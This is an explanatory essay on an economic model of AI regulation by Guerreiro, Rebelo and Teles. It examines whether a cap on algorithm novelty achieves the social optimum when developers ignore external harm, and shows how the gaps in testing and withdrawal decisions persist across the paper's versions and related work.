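# Can a Ban on Risky AI Development Achieve the Social Optimum When Developers Ignore Harm to Others?

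## The question and the model behind it

A ban on risky AI development forbids companies from building systems above some level of danger. The usual economic case for a ban is that a developer collects the revenue from its product while most of the harm falls on other people, many of whom never bought it. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will tend to take risks that society would reject. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) used a small mathematical model to ask whether a ban corrects this.

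The paper's answer depends on whether anyone can undo a release. If nobody can, a ban set at the right level is enough by itself to achieve the social optimum. If developers can test a system on a few people to learn how harmful it is, and can withdraw it afterwards, a ban is in general not enough. It restricts what developers build, but they still decide whether to test a system and whether to withdraw it if it proves harmful.

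João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles are economists at UCLA, Northwestern University and the Portuguese central bank. They studied bans because lawmakers were considering them. The European Commission had proposed sorting AI into four risk tiers (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and banning the unacceptable tier. The model's counterpart to this ban is an upper limit on how far a new algorithm may depart from existing ones. Guerreiro and colleagues claim only that the limit resembles the European ban, which seems right because the European ban targets particular applications and the model doesn't include applications.

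### Externality, planner, optimum

A bar owner lives above her bar in an apartment building with twenty other residents. Louder music brings in more customers but keeps all twenty-one residents awake. She sets the volume by weighing her revenue against her own lost sleep. The other residents' lost sleep is an externality, meaning a harm to others that she doesn't consider when making her decision.

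Economists imagine a planner who counts everything: the takings, the customers' enjoyment and twenty-one people's sleep. The social optimum, or first best, is the volume this planner would choose. It gives us a standard for judging rules, and we can use it without believing that such a person could exist or should run the building.

A rule implements the optimum if the owner makes the planner's choices under it while still thinking only of herself. A volume limit does this as long as volume is the only thing she decides. But suppose she has bought a new sound system and nobody knows how far the bass will carry. She then makes two more decisions that the volume limit doesn't control: whether to test the system for ten minutes on a quiet Tuesday before opening night, and whether to unplug it once the neighbours complain.

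Implementation is a demanding standard: a rule fails it if it allows even one wrong decision, even if it prevents a lot of harm. When Guerreiro and colleagues call a ban insufficient, they mean that it fails this standard, not that it is useless or worse than having no rule.

### The model

The economy has N households and one developer. The developer first chooses ℓ, the novelty of its algorithm, measured as its distance from existing technology; at ℓ = 0 nothing is new. Rebelo gave two examples in an interview for Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024). The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, would have a high ℓ because it broke sharply with earlier language software, while better face recognition on a phone would have a low ℓ.

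A household that buys a licence gets a benefit of u(ℓ) × µ, where ℓ is the algorithm's novelty and µ is the number of households using it. The benefit grows with µ, just as a messaging app becomes more useful when more of a user's friends have it. It also grows with novelty, but each further increase in novelty adds less than the one before.

Use of the algorithm harms everyone, including people who don't buy it. The harms Guerreiro and colleagues have in mind include political polarisation, fraud, false information and financial instability. The harm to each person is ϕ(ℓ)² × µ², so it rises steeply with the number of users. The term ϕ(ℓ) is a random number that nobody knows in advance and whose average is zero. Because it is squared, any departure from zero, up or down, causes harm. The average of the square is σ²(ℓ), which the three economists call uncertainty.

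In the model, σ² is both the variance of ϕ and the expected external harm, so a more uncertain algorithm is more harmful on average. In everyday speech, by contrast, an uncertain technology might turn out to be harmful or beneficial. Existing technology has a σ² of zero, and σ² rises faster and faster as novelty increases. In Kellogg Insight, Rebelo compared this to fifteenth-century explorers, who knew less about the dangers ahead the further they sailed from home.

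Only the average harm matters in these calculations, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. Anyone who gives catastrophes more weight than this would want an even more cautious planner.

Developing the algorithm costs f(ℓ), which also rises faster and faster with novelty. As the only seller, the developer then charges u(ℓ) × µ, the most that any household will pay, and so captures the entire benefit to users. This price moves money from households to the developer but leaves the total unchanged. A seller that captured only part of the benefit would have some reason to build too little, which would work against its reason to build too much. Because the developer captures all of it, external harm is the only thing that can make its choice differ from the social optimum.

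The households do not restrain it either. A single purchase makes no noticeable difference to the harm, so each household decides whether to buy by comparing only its own benefit with the price.

What the developer earns and suffers now follows. Selling µ licences at a price of u(ℓ) × µ brings in u(ℓ)µ². The developer lives in the same society as everyone else and bears the harm as one person would, which costs it σ²(ℓ)µ² on average. Since revenue and harm both grow with µ², selling to half the population never makes sense. If u(ℓ) exceeds σ²(ℓ) the developer sells to all N households, and otherwise to none. When it sells, its objective is

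[u(ℓ) − σ²(ℓ)]N² − f(ℓ).

The planner adds the developer's wellbeing to that of the households. The price drops out, because what one side pays the other receives. (The households' fixed income drops out too, since no decision affects it.) The benefit and the development cost are the same as before. The harm, however, now counts for N households as well as for the developer:

[u(ℓ) − (N+1)σ²(ℓ)]N² − f(ℓ).

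The two formulas differ only in the factor N+1. Suppose there are 99 households and an algorithm has u = 10 and σ² = 1. The developer's bracket is 10 − 1 = 9, so the developer gains from release. The planner's bracket is 10 − 100 = −90. Before development costs, society loses ten times what the developer gains. The harm to the other N people, which the developer ignores, grows with novelty. This is why Guerreiro and colleagues find that the developer chooses too high an ℓ whenever release is final.

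The model assumes that the developer bears exactly one person's share of the harm. A real company could bear much more, because it has staff and shareholders who live with the consequences, a reputation to lose, and customers who may sue. A firm whose owners live far from the damage could bear less. In either case, a developer that gives the harm any weight below the full N+1 will accept some algorithms that the planner would refuse. The one-person assumption does affect the size of the disagreement, which becomes very large in a country of millions.

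### Adding a test and a second decision

Up to this point, a release is final and nobody learns anything beforehand. Guerreiro and colleagues' second setting has two periods, weighted 1 − β and β. The developer chooses ℓ and pays f(ℓ) at the start, then sells µ₁ licences in the first period. If µ₁ is above zero, everyone learns the true external harm ϕ² before the second period. The developer then chooses a new number of licences to sell, µ₂, which can be zero.

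The three economists use "beta testing" to mean releasing a product to a tiny group in the first period to measure its effect on other people. Software companies use the phrase for finding out whether customers like a product. While the test runs, everyone else goes without the product's benefit. If the first period is short compared with the product's life, β is close to one and very little benefit is lost. If β is zero, only the first period matters and the model reduces to the earlier one, in which release is final.

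The model rests on the generous assumption that a test with a handful of users reveals any harm exactly. That may be reasonable for a system that gives dangerous instructions to whoever asks. It is much less reasonable for one that distorts elections, because the damage comes from millions of people using it at once and fifty testers would show little of it. The later versions of the paper relax the assumption, first by letting a test leave some doubt and then by making small tests less likely to reveal anything.

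With testing in the model, the social optimum includes when to test and when to stop selling, as well as how novel the product should be. A limit on novelty, ℓ, leaves the first two decisions to the developer. This is the reasoning behind Rebelo's comment to Kellogg Insight that a ban "might be useful, but it's not enough". His explanation in the interview is looser: a system that regulators first classed as low-risk can still have really bad consequences. In the model, a developer that learns of extreme harm withdraws the product voluntarily, because its share of the damage outweighs the revenue. The harmful products that a ban allows and that stay on sale are the moderately harmful ones, which the planner would stop but which are still profitable for the developer.

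### How the paper changed

The model's treatment of bans has changed over several revisions. In January 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues kept the November 2023 set-up, in which the developer chooses novelty and the text explicitly discusses a ban. They corrected the formula for limited liability, a ceiling on what a developer can have to pay for harm, which the first version had written as a floor. They also added harm that users do to themselves when an algorithm manipulates them. In September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues renamed novelty the "innovation level" and allowed some uncertainty to remain after a test. They also dropped the extra benefit from having many users, so that totals grow with N instead of N². They newly considered whether a regulator would stick to a strict rule once a developer had already built something useful in breach of it. In the March 2025 version of *Regulating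 Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) start with an algorithm that already exists, so the developer no longer chooses its novelty. The problem in this version is that developers are more optimistic about harm than society is, and the regulator cannot see their beliefs. The May 2026 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) keeps that starting point and allows for a developer that bears none of the harm.

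A finding from one version of the paper may not hold in another. In the November 2023 and January 2024 versions, a limit on novelty is enough when release is final. The May 2026 version has a similar result, that when nobody can reverse a release, the best policy is simply to allow or forbid the release of a finished algorithm. The statement that banning high-risk development falls short appears in the versions of November 2023, January 2024, September 2024 and March 2025. The first version also introduced an example in which the planner wants more novelty than the developer does, and a proposal to combine compulsory testing with limited liability. The September 2024 version added an analysis of a rule that the regulator would later want to break. It also added the argument that Pigouvian taxes, which charge a developer for the harm it does to others, are unworkable, partly because a regulator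 cannot observe the developer's beliefs and the developer gains by pretending to be pessimistic. The 2025 and 2026 versions turn that argument into a formal result.

A regulator who decides on testing, and then approves or refuses release based on the results, does not reach the social optimum in the 2023 and 2024 versions but does in the 2025 and 2026 versions. Each finding is correct for its own model. In the earlier model, the developer can aim for too much novelty even knowing that approval will depend on the test. Testing and approval cannot prevent this one mistake, because the regulator sees the algorithm only once it exists. The later model removes the developer's choice of novelty, so the mistake cannot occur.

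## When a ban alone is enough

A ban alone achieves the social optimum if nobody can learn anything about an algorithm's external harm until the whole population is using it, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Some real releases come close to meeting both conditions. A small test would miss some harms, and withdrawal is hard once other people have copied the technology. According to Kellogg Insight, OpenAI could not undo the transformer's effects by taking ChatGPT off the market, because so many open-source applications now contain the transformer.

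Both conditions matter, because a developer that cannot recall its software but can test it first still has to decide whether to test.

### Why the developer goes too far

Write V(ℓ) for the developer's payoff and W(ℓ) for social value, using the two formulas given with the model. They differ only in the factor N+1, so

V(ℓ) = W(ℓ) + Nσ²(ℓ)N².

The developer ignores the harm to the N households, so its payoff is the social value plus that harm.

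To find the best level of novelty, economists ask what one more small step would add. A prime marks a rate of change: u′ is the extra benefit from a little more novelty, (σ²)′ the extra expected harm to each person, and f′ the extra development cost. The planner stops at ℓ*, where the extra benefit only just covers the extra harm and cost:

[u′(ℓ*) − (N+1)(σ²)′(ℓ*)]N² − f′(ℓ*) = 0.

The unregulated developer stops at ℓᵉ, where the same is true of its own accounts:

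[u′(ℓᵉ) − (σ²)′(ℓᵉ)]N² − f′(ℓᵉ) = 0.

Substituting the planner's choice ℓ* into the left side of the developer's first-order condition gives the left side of the planner's condition, which is zero at ℓ*, plus N³(σ²)′(ℓ*), which is positive because harm rises with novelty. So the developer still gains by going beyond the point where the planner would stop. Each further step brings less extra benefit and more extra harm and cost, so the gain shrinks until it reaches zero at ℓᵉ, which must lie above ℓ*. This is Proposition 1 in the model's first version.

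Guerreiro and colleagues also give a more general proof, using a 1994 method by Milgrom and Shannon. The developer's payoff is social value plus the harm the developer ignores, and that harm grows with novelty. Any increase in novelty that does not reduce social value must therefore raise the developer's payoff. If the developer chose less novelty than the planner's level, ℓ*, moving up to ℓ* would not reduce social value. It would therefore raise the developer's payoff, so the original choice could not have been the developer's best. The proof requires only that harm rises with novelty, regardless of the exact shape of the curves.

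In the model, the first step beyond existing technology brings benefit at an unlimited rate, while harm and cost start rising at a limited rate. The planner therefore always wants some novelty. Because this result is built into the assumptions, the model is not evidence for or against the view that society should build nothing new in a certain area.

### Why a cap at ℓ* works

Suppose the law forbids any algorithm more novel than ℓ*. Below that level, more novelty raises both social value and the harm that the developer ignores. The developer's payoff is the sum of the two, so it rises with novelty up to ℓ*, and the developer builds exactly at ℓ*.

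The developer is also willing to build at ℓ*, because social value there is positive and its own payoff is higher still. It also releases the algorithm to everyone, as the planner would. The planner releases at ℓ* because the benefit u exceeds (N+1)σ², the harm to N+1 people, so u also exceeds σ², the only harm the developer counts. The developer makes no other decision that could differ from the planner's.

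The argument applies to any developer that ignores part of the harm. A company that cared about ten people's share of the harm instead of one person's would also build up to the cap, and so would a company that was too optimistic about the risks. The regulator therefore doesn't need to find out what the developer believes or how much it cares. This is an advantage over a tax on expected harm, which depends on beliefs that the developer has reason to misstate.

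Some expected harm remains at ℓ*. More generally, Korinek and Balwit (2022) think in *Aligned with Whom?* that for most AI systems, society should weigh the harm to others properly and not try to reduce it to zero. They accept that some systems, such as many forms of mass surveillance, may be too harmful to deploy at all.

At the optimum, every household is also worse off than if the algorithm had never existed, because the price equals the household's entire benefit and the household still bears its share of the harm, σ²(ℓ*)N² on average. The developer gains more than the households lose together. Guerreiro and colleagues note that lump-sum transfers could divide the net gain in any way. A cap includes no such transfers, so a government that wanted households to share in the gain would have to arrange them separately.

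### Two bans that are easy to confuse

A cap at ℓ* forbids some algorithms that would do more good than harm. An algorithm slightly above ℓ* is better than nothing, but a slightly less novel one is better still, and the cap makes the developer build that one.

Legislators may have in mind a more permissive ban that forbids an algorithm only if society would be better off without it. This break-even ban allows every algorithm up to the level of novelty at which W(ℓ) falls to zero. In their proof, Guerreiro and colleagues call that level the maximum the planner would consider admissible. This level is higher than ℓ*, where W(ℓ) peaks.

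Suppose the bar from earlier has a volume dial that runs from 0 to 10. The best setting for everyone together is 4, and at 8 the lost sleep cancels out the benefit of the music. Without a law, the owner would choose 7. A law against any volume above 8 wouldn't affect her, although 7 is much too loud. If she had wanted 9, the law would make her turn the music down to 8, where the building as a whole is no better off than in silence. Only a limit of 4 produces the best result.

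The same two outcomes are possible for AI. If the unregulated developer's product would be worth having on balance, a break-even ban changes nothing. If it would be harmful on balance, the developer moves back to the break-even point, where harm and development costs equal the benefit, so society avoids a loss but gains nothing.

Which outcome is more likely depends on how much harm the developer ignores. In a country of millions, the developer ignores almost all of the harm and will usually go past the break-even point, unless the harm to each person is tiny or rising development costs stop it early.

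### The same question for a finished algorithm

In the May 2026 version of the model, the regulator decides only whether the developer may release an existing algorithm. For irreversible release, the special case β = 0, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy is to allow release if

u − σ²ₛ,ᵢ ≥ (N + χ)σ²ₛ,ₑ

and to forbid it otherwise. The left side is the benefit to a user minus the harm that users can expect to do to themselves. On the right, σ²ₛ,ₑ is the expected external harm to each person. The letter s means that both estimates of harm are society's and not the developer's. The number χ is 1 if the developer suffers from the external harm like any household and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. In words, the regulator allows release when the benefit covers the expected harm to everyone.

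This break-even rule achieves the optimum here because the design is already finished. Refusing this algorithm would not get the regulator a slightly less novel and more valuable one, so the only choice is between this algorithm and nothing. The formula leaves out development cost because the developer has already spent that money, and refusing release will not recover it.

The rule would work badly on a developer that was still designing its product. Suppose that in the 2023 model the regulator approves any finished algorithm whose benefit is at least as large as the harm to everyone. A developer that wants more novelty than this allows will choose the most novelty that the regulator will approve. The benefit then only offsets the harm, so society is worse off by the development cost than if the developer had built nothing, even though the regulator judged the finished product correctly.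 A rule on novelty therefore has to apply before development starts.

### What the regulator has to know

To set the cap at ℓ*, the regulator needs to know the benefits, expected harm and development costs at each level of novelty, including levels that nobody has reached. Developers probably know more about much of this than governments do. In the September 2024 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues cite a count of 81 large AI models, of which industry had built 71 on its own and governments had built two. They conclude that governments need to invest heavily in computing power and expertise before they can judge such systems.

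A small error in setting the cap does little harm, because social value changes little near its peak. The effect of a large error depends on whether the cap is too high or too low. A cap above ℓᵉ has no effect. A cap between ℓ* and ℓᵉ moves the developer closer to ℓ*, so it is always better than no cap. A cap below ℓ* gives up benefits that were worth their risks. It can be worse than no cap, but only if the unregulated product would have done more good than harm. If that product would have done net harm, even a ban on all novelty is an improvement. Giving catastrophic harm extra weight makes a cap that is too high more worrying.

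Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, worry more about caps that are too low. They argue that markets usually give innovators too little reward, and that overly strict AI rules make this worse and reduce experimentation. This problem does not arise in the model because the developer is assumed to capture the whole benefit. If users instead keep a quarter of it, the developer ignores a quarter of the extra benefit from each step as well as the extra harm to others. If the ignored benefit is larger than the ignored harm at ℓ*, the developer stops too early, and a cap cannot make it go further. Which is larger will vary between products, so the general finding about innovation does not determine where to cap a particular kind of AI.

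A limit can be better than a tax even when the regulator cannot see a firm's costs. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two in 1974. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise his result, a limit is better when the extra cost of each further step changes relatively little from one step to the next, because a slightly wrong tax would then move the firm's choice a long way. If more novelty adds little to an AI company's costs, a tax that is a little too low could lead to far more novelty than the regulator intended, while a cap would prevent that.

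There may also be no agreed ℓ*. Korinek and Balwit point out that people's differing preferences often do not add up to a complete ranking of society's options. People may agree that one option is better than two others without agreeing on how to rank those two. Similarly, people might broadly agree that some systems are too novel, but not on which of the milder ones is best. Such a society could ban the extremes but could not identify the optimal cap.

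### Measuring novelty before development

Nobody can measure ℓ directly. A regulator might instead use the computing power that a developer plans to use for training, which can be measured. But a larger copy of a familiar design needs more computing power without being very novel, and a new design may need little. In such cases, a cap on computing power would restrict the wrong projects.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) rejects the whole approach, stating that policy "cannot credibly cap capabilities", and recommends making the companies that deploy AI pay for the harm it does. This is a serious objection to the cap because the proof assumes that developers obey it. It is less damaging to a ban on release, because a product on sale to the whole population is much easier to notice than a research project.

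A regulator that sees only finished algorithms could threaten to refuse any that depart from ℓ*. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this threat would achieve the optimum if developers could rely on the regulator to carry it out. But the regulator faces a problem of time inconsistency, meaning that it would want to break its own rule when the time came to apply it. Once a developer has paid to develop an algorithm slightly above ℓ*, refusing it would waste an algorithm that does more good than harm. A developer that expects the regulator to give in will build too much. In the irreversible case, the strict cap then becomes the approval rule for finished algorithms, with the wasteful result described above.

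### One scale and one kind of developer

The cap also relies on novelty and risk rising together. A familiar language model trained to write convincing scams is not very novel but may be very harmful. A new method for predicting the weather may be very novel but not very harmful. If both kinds of product exist, a novelty cap will allow some dangerous ones and forbid some safe ones.

A limit on expected external harm avoids this problem, however many ways designs can differ. Suppose the law sets the limit at the expected harm per person of the planner's best design. Every permitted design then has no more social value than that design and does no more expected harm to others. The developer counts everything the planner counts except harm to others, so its payoff is social value plus that harm. No permitted design therefore gives the developer a higher payoff than the planner's best design.

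A harm limit requires a harder measurement, because the regulator must estimate the harm from each proposed design before anyone has built it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper on how to pace AI development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be, follows Weitzman in observing that each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. A novelty cap fixes how far developers go but leaves the amount of harm uncertain. With a harm limit, the uncertainty is about how much innovation the rule will permit.

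Even a well-measured harm limit needs a different level for each kind of developer. A company making tools for cancer diagnosis may offer benefits that justify more risk than a company making automated advertising. One limit for both will be too strict for the first company, too loose for the second, or both. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, using a model where several sectors adopt a risky technology while society gradually learns how dangerous it is. They find that a uniform rule across sectors helps but generally does not achieve the optimum. Separate limits would fit better, but the regulator would then need the full set of estimates for every sector, and companies would have a reason to classify their work under the sector with the loosest limit.

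## The testing and release decisions a ban leaves wrong

A developer that can test a product and later withdraw it makes two decisions that a cap on novelty does not control. The two-period model gives exact limits on how much expected harm the developer accepts before it tests the product and how much known harm it accepts before it withdraws the product. Both limits are far higher than the planner's.

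The first period has weight 1 − β and the second has weight β. Either a test or a full release in the first period reveals the external harm ϕ². A test is useful only if its result can change what the developer does in the second period, so it is easiest to start with that period.

### Staying on sale

By the second period, the developer has already spent the development cost, so that cost no longer affects its choice. Selling to all N households brings in uN², and the developer's own share of the harm is ϕ²N². It therefore sells to everyone if ϕ² is at most u, and withdraws the product if ϕ² is higher. The planner counts the harm to N+1 people, so it keeps the product on sale only if ϕ² is at most u/(N+1).

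Each household pays uN for its licence, so the developer's total revenue is uN². The planner withdraws the product when the harm to each person exceeds about the price of one licence, but the developer withdraws it only when that harm exceeds the company's entire revenue. In a country of millions, hardly anything short of a catastrophe would do that much damage to one person.

The release gap is the range of known external harm between the two limits, where the developer keeps selling but the planner would withdraw the product. The bar owner has a release gap too. Once she knows how far the bass carries, she unplugs the new sound system only if her own lost sleep matters more to her than the extra takings, even if the noise keeps the twenty other residents awake all night.

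### Testing before release

Guerreiro and colleagues first show that learning the harm is always worth something to the developer. Without the information, it has to make one choice, to sell or not to sell, whatever the harm turns out to be. With the information, it can sell if ϕ² is below u and withdraw if ϕ² is above u. In symbols,

E[max(u − ϕ², 0)] > max(u − σ², 0),

where E stands for the average over everything ϕ² might turn out to be. The inequality holds as long as ϕ² has some chance of falling on each side of u. The developer therefore always sells to somebody in the first period, and only has to decide to how many people.

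If σ² is no more than u, selling to everyone brings an expected profit in the first period and reveals the harm as well as a test would, so the developer has no reason to wait. If σ² is above u, the developer would expect a net loss from a full release, so it sells to the smallest group that still reveals the harm. The planner applies the same reasoning but counts the harm to N+1 people, so it releases immediately only if σ² is no more than u/(N+1) and otherwise tests. The range between u/(N+1) and u is the testing gap, in which the developer releases immediately but the planner would test first.

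The same two limits apply in both periods, to the expected harm σ² in the first and to the known harm ϕ² in the second:

| Size of the harm | Developer, period one | Planner, period one | Developer, period two | Planner, period two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to u/(N+1) | releases to all | releases to all | sells | sells |
| Between u/(N+1) and u | releases to all | tests | sells | withdraws |
| Above u | tests | tests | withdraws | withdraws |

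These results are Propositions 2 to 5 of the 2023 version. In the earlier example with 99 households and u = 10, the planner's limit is 0.1 and the developer's is 10. The algorithm's expected harm is 1, so the developer would release it to everyone and the planner would test it.

Some developers defend learning through release. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who accepts that AI's risks are real and believes that the only appropriate way to address them "is to ship product and learn". In the 2023 model, a full release provides as much information as a test, but with a test nearly everyone avoids the harm of the first period.

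That advantage can be small. For a given design, the model implies that skipping a test the planner would have run costs society

(1 − β)[(N+1)σ² − u]N².

The loss from skipping the test approaches zero as β approaches one, meaning that the test is short compared with the product's life. The loss from the release gap has weight β, so it does not shrink as β rises. If harm shows up within weeks and the product sells for years, refusing to withdraw the product does far more damage than skipping the test.

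This ranking depends on the model's assumption that withdrawal ends the harm completely. If copies keep circulating, or if the product has already distorted an election, some of the first period's harm continues into the second. Skipping the test is then much more harmful, and "ship and learn" becomes harder to defend.

### How large a test should be

In the 2023 model, the developer and the planner both test when expected harm is above u, and they have no remaining disagreement because testing on a handful of users reveals everything about the harm. In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues allow for small tests that reveal nothing. A test on µ₁ people reveals something about the harm with probability (µ₁/κ)^α, where κ is the number of people needed for certainty. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 0, the more likely a small test is to reveal something.

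A bigger test is more likely to succeed but exposes more people to the product. Guerreiro and colleagues write Λ for the expected value of the information divided by the expected cost of selling to one more person during the test. The best size for the test is then

µ₁ = [αΛN/κ]^(1/(1−α)) × κ,

up to a maximum of κ. The developer's Λ is higher than the planner's, because the developer leaves out most of the harm that the test does and most of the harm that a later release might do. It therefore tests on too many people. If α is one half, the size of the test grows with the square of Λ, so a developer whose Λ is three times the planner's runs a test nine times as large. A novelty cap does not limit the size of a test, so this mistake also survives a ban.

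### Why a ban misses these decisions

A development ban has to rely on a product's novelty or expected harm, because that is all a regulator can know before anyone builds it. But the release gap depends on the harm people discover afterwards.

Suppose a company plans a small change to how its social media app ranks posts. The design is familiar and its expected harm is low, so a sensible ban allows it. A year later, researchers find that the new ranking spreads false claims and distorts elections, which harms people who have never opened the app. The total harm is larger than the benefit to users, but the owners' share of that harm is small compared with the revenue, so the company keeps the new ranking. The company has not broken the ban, and the regulator was not wrong to allow the design.

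Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that simply banning the development of high-risk algorithms is "insufficient to implement the social optimum". In the September 2024 version of their paper, they explain that the developer's choices differ from the planner's at intermediate levels of uncertainty, where a ban on the highest risks does not apply.

A ban on only the riskiest algorithms can eliminate testing. Suppose it forbids every algorithm with a σ² above u. Those are the algorithms the developer would have tested voluntarily, and the developer releases all the algorithms that remain legal untested.

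A stricter ban that forbids every algorithm with a σ² above u/(N+1) closes the testing gap, because the planner would also release the remaining algorithms without a test. The release gap remains because σ² is only an average, and the harm of a particular product can turn out much higher.

Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that a quantity that is never negative has at most a one-in-ten chance of exceeding ten times its average. So if a ban keeps expected harm to a tenth of u/(N+1), there is at most a one-in-ten chance that a permitted product turns out harmful enough for the planner to withdraw it. Lowering the cap further reduces that chance, but it also forbids products that a test might have shown to be safe.

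If a product will turn out either almost harmless or so harmful that even the developer would withdraw it, the developer and the planner make the same choice in the second period, so the release gap is empty. The gap matters for products that may do moderate harm, such as a steady increase in fraud or political hostility.

The gap between the developer's and the planner's decisions also remains when a test leaves some doubt about the harm. In the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test gives only an estimate of ϕ. Expected harm is then the square of that estimate plus the remaining uncertainty, and the developer and the planner each compare it with the same limit as before. A developer may therefore withdraw a product that looked nearly harmless in the test if too much uncertainty remains, but the planner's limit on expected harm is still N+1 times lower than the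 developer's.

### How much a developer would have to care

The developer in the 2023 model gives other people's harm no weight at all. The formulas extend directly to a developer that gives a weight w to the harm of each other person, where w is 0 for complete indifference and 1 for the planner's attitude. Concern for households adds only their harm to the developer's calculation, since the price already takes away their whole benefit. The developer now releases without a test if σ² is no more than

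u/(1 + wN),

and keeps selling if ϕ² is no more than the same amount. Dividing this by the planner's limit gives (N+1)/(1+wN), which is close to 1/w when N is large. A developer that counts a tenth of the harm to others therefore tolerates about ten times as much harm as the planner would. At that limit, it sells a product whose total harm is ten times its total benefit.

Even a little concern for others brings a developer much closer to the planner's limit. In a country of 100 million people, a developer with w = 0 tolerates about 100 million times that limit, while one with w = 0.01 tolerates about 100 times the limit. But the gaps close completely only at w = 1.

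The assumption that the developer captures the entire benefit explains only a small part of the gaps. A developer that captured 1% of the benefit and had no concern for others would keep selling until ϕ² reached 1% of u, which is still far above u/(N+1) in a country of millions.

The limits also depend on the developer's own exposure to the external harm, χ, which Guerreiro and colleagues vary in the May 2026 version. Ignoring harm to users, the developer sells if u is at least χ times the expected external harm, and the planner's limit is u/(N+χ). The table's limits assume χ = 1. At χ = 0 the developer bears none of the external harm, so it never tests before release, and no amount of known external harm makes it withdraw. Both gaps then have no upper end. The planner's limit rises only slightly, from u/(N+1) to u/N.

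A developer with exposure χ and concern w has a limit of u/(χ + wN). In a large country, wN is far bigger than χ unless w is almost zero, so the owners' exposure to harm from their product matters much less than their concern for everyone else. Exposure matters mainly when a developer is indifferent to others and faces a disaster so large that its own losses would exceed its revenue.

Some developers hold back well before that point. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues see this as the kind of beta testing that their model predicts. But an indifferent developer in their model tests only if it expects its own share of the harm to exceed the revenue from a full release, and that seems unlikely to have been Anthropic's reasoning. Concern for other people explains the decision more easily. So does concern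 about reputation or future regulation, which would affect a company's choices much as a higher w would. One restricted release is not enough to tell how high w is, or whether the company would withdraw a profitable product already on sale.

### Developers who expect less harm

Even a developer that cares about everyone equally will release too much if it underestimates the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers expect no more harm than the rest of society does, and usually less. If a developer expects a fraction k of the harm society expects, its limit, measured by society's estimate, rises to u/[k(1 + wN)]. In a large country this is about 1/(kw) times the planner's limit. With w = 1 and k = 0.1, the developer would release a product with about ten times the expected harm the planner would accept, while believing that it was acting for the common good.

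Optimism matters only for harm that the developer counts. If the developer cares about nobody else and χ = 0, it multiplies its estimate of the external harm by zero, so a more accurate estimate would not change what it does.

In the 2023 model, testing settles the disagreement because everyone learns the exact harm, so developers' optimism could widen the testing gap but not the release gap. Tests in the May 2026 version leave some doubt, and developers can remain more optimistic than society about what is still unknown. When they do, both gaps widen. Optimism also makes a test look more valuable and less costly to the developer, so it runs even larger tests.

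Guerreiro and colleagues offer only weak evidence that developers are more optimistic about AI than the public. They note that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton dismissed such fears as overblown. These examples show that experts disagree and that some of the worried ones have worked for developers, but not how developers as a group compare with the public. There is still reason to expect developers to be more optimistic, because people who think a product is dangerous are less likely to spend years building it.

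Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs. But if the developer's lower estimate is accurate, some of the releases they count as mistakes do more good than harm.

A novelty cap still restrains an optimistic developer, but the developer's beliefs determine whether it tests a permitted product and when it withdraws it.

### Harms that users overlook

A product can also harm its own users in ways they ignore when they buy it, for instance by exploiting poor self-control or misleading them. Economists call such harms internalities. Guerreiro and colleagues give the possible example of people who rely on language models to save effort now and neglect the long-run effects on their memory and independence.

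Users who foresee a harm to themselves will pay only the benefit, u, minus the harm they expect. The developer's revenue therefore falls as the expected harm rises, which gives the developer some incentive to limit the harm. If users overlook the harm, they pay the full u and the developer loses no revenue.

In an appendix to the January 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues consider the case where the only harm is overlooked harm to users. The developer does not use its own product, so it releases to everyone in the first period and keeps selling to everyone in the second, however much harm is discovered. The planner would test if σ² was above u and withdraw if ϕ² was above u. The limit is u rather than u/(N+1) because each person's use harms only that person. The developer also ignores the harm when choosing how novel to make the product, and increases novelty until the extra revenue no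 longer covers the extra development cost. A cap could correct the choice of novelty, but it would not make the developer test the product or withdraw it.

The May 2026 version includes both external harm and an expected harm i to each user. The planner's limit on external harm is (u − i)/(N+χ) whether or not users notice i. The developer's limit is (u − i)/χ if users take i into account and u/χ if they overlook it, so the gap between the two limits widens when users overlook i. If i is greater than u, the product leaves its buyers worse off, and the planner would withdraw it even if it harmed nobody else. If users overlook i, the developer would keep selling the product as long as its own share of the external harm stayed below its revenue.

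Guerreiro and colleagues say that internalities separate private from social incentives more than externalities do, because the developer bears some of the external harm and none of the internal harm. This holds at χ = 1, but at χ = 0 the developer bears neither, so neither affects its decisions. A bigger difference in incentives also does not necessarily mean a bigger loss, because an overlooked internal harm falls on one user at a time, while an external harm of the same size falls on everyone.

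### Companies with social motives

Leading AI companies say they do care about other people. Anthropic's stated aim is to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", and OpenAI adopted a cap on investors' returns. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) start from such claims and ask how a company that meant them would price and release its AI. Nils Lehr is an economist at the International Monetary Fund, and Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

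The company in their model is the only seller of an AI that can do certain jobs. It values its profit and the welfare of households, and it also wants to avoid cutting workers' wages below their original level. A seller interested only in profit follows Lerner's rule,

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε,

where P is the price, MC is the cost of producing one more unit, and ε measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 on the right with a number M that reflects the company's motives. Concern for total welfare lowers M, which means lower prices and wider access. Concern about wage losses raises M. Concern about inequality can move it either way, depending on whether the AI competes with poor or rich workers.

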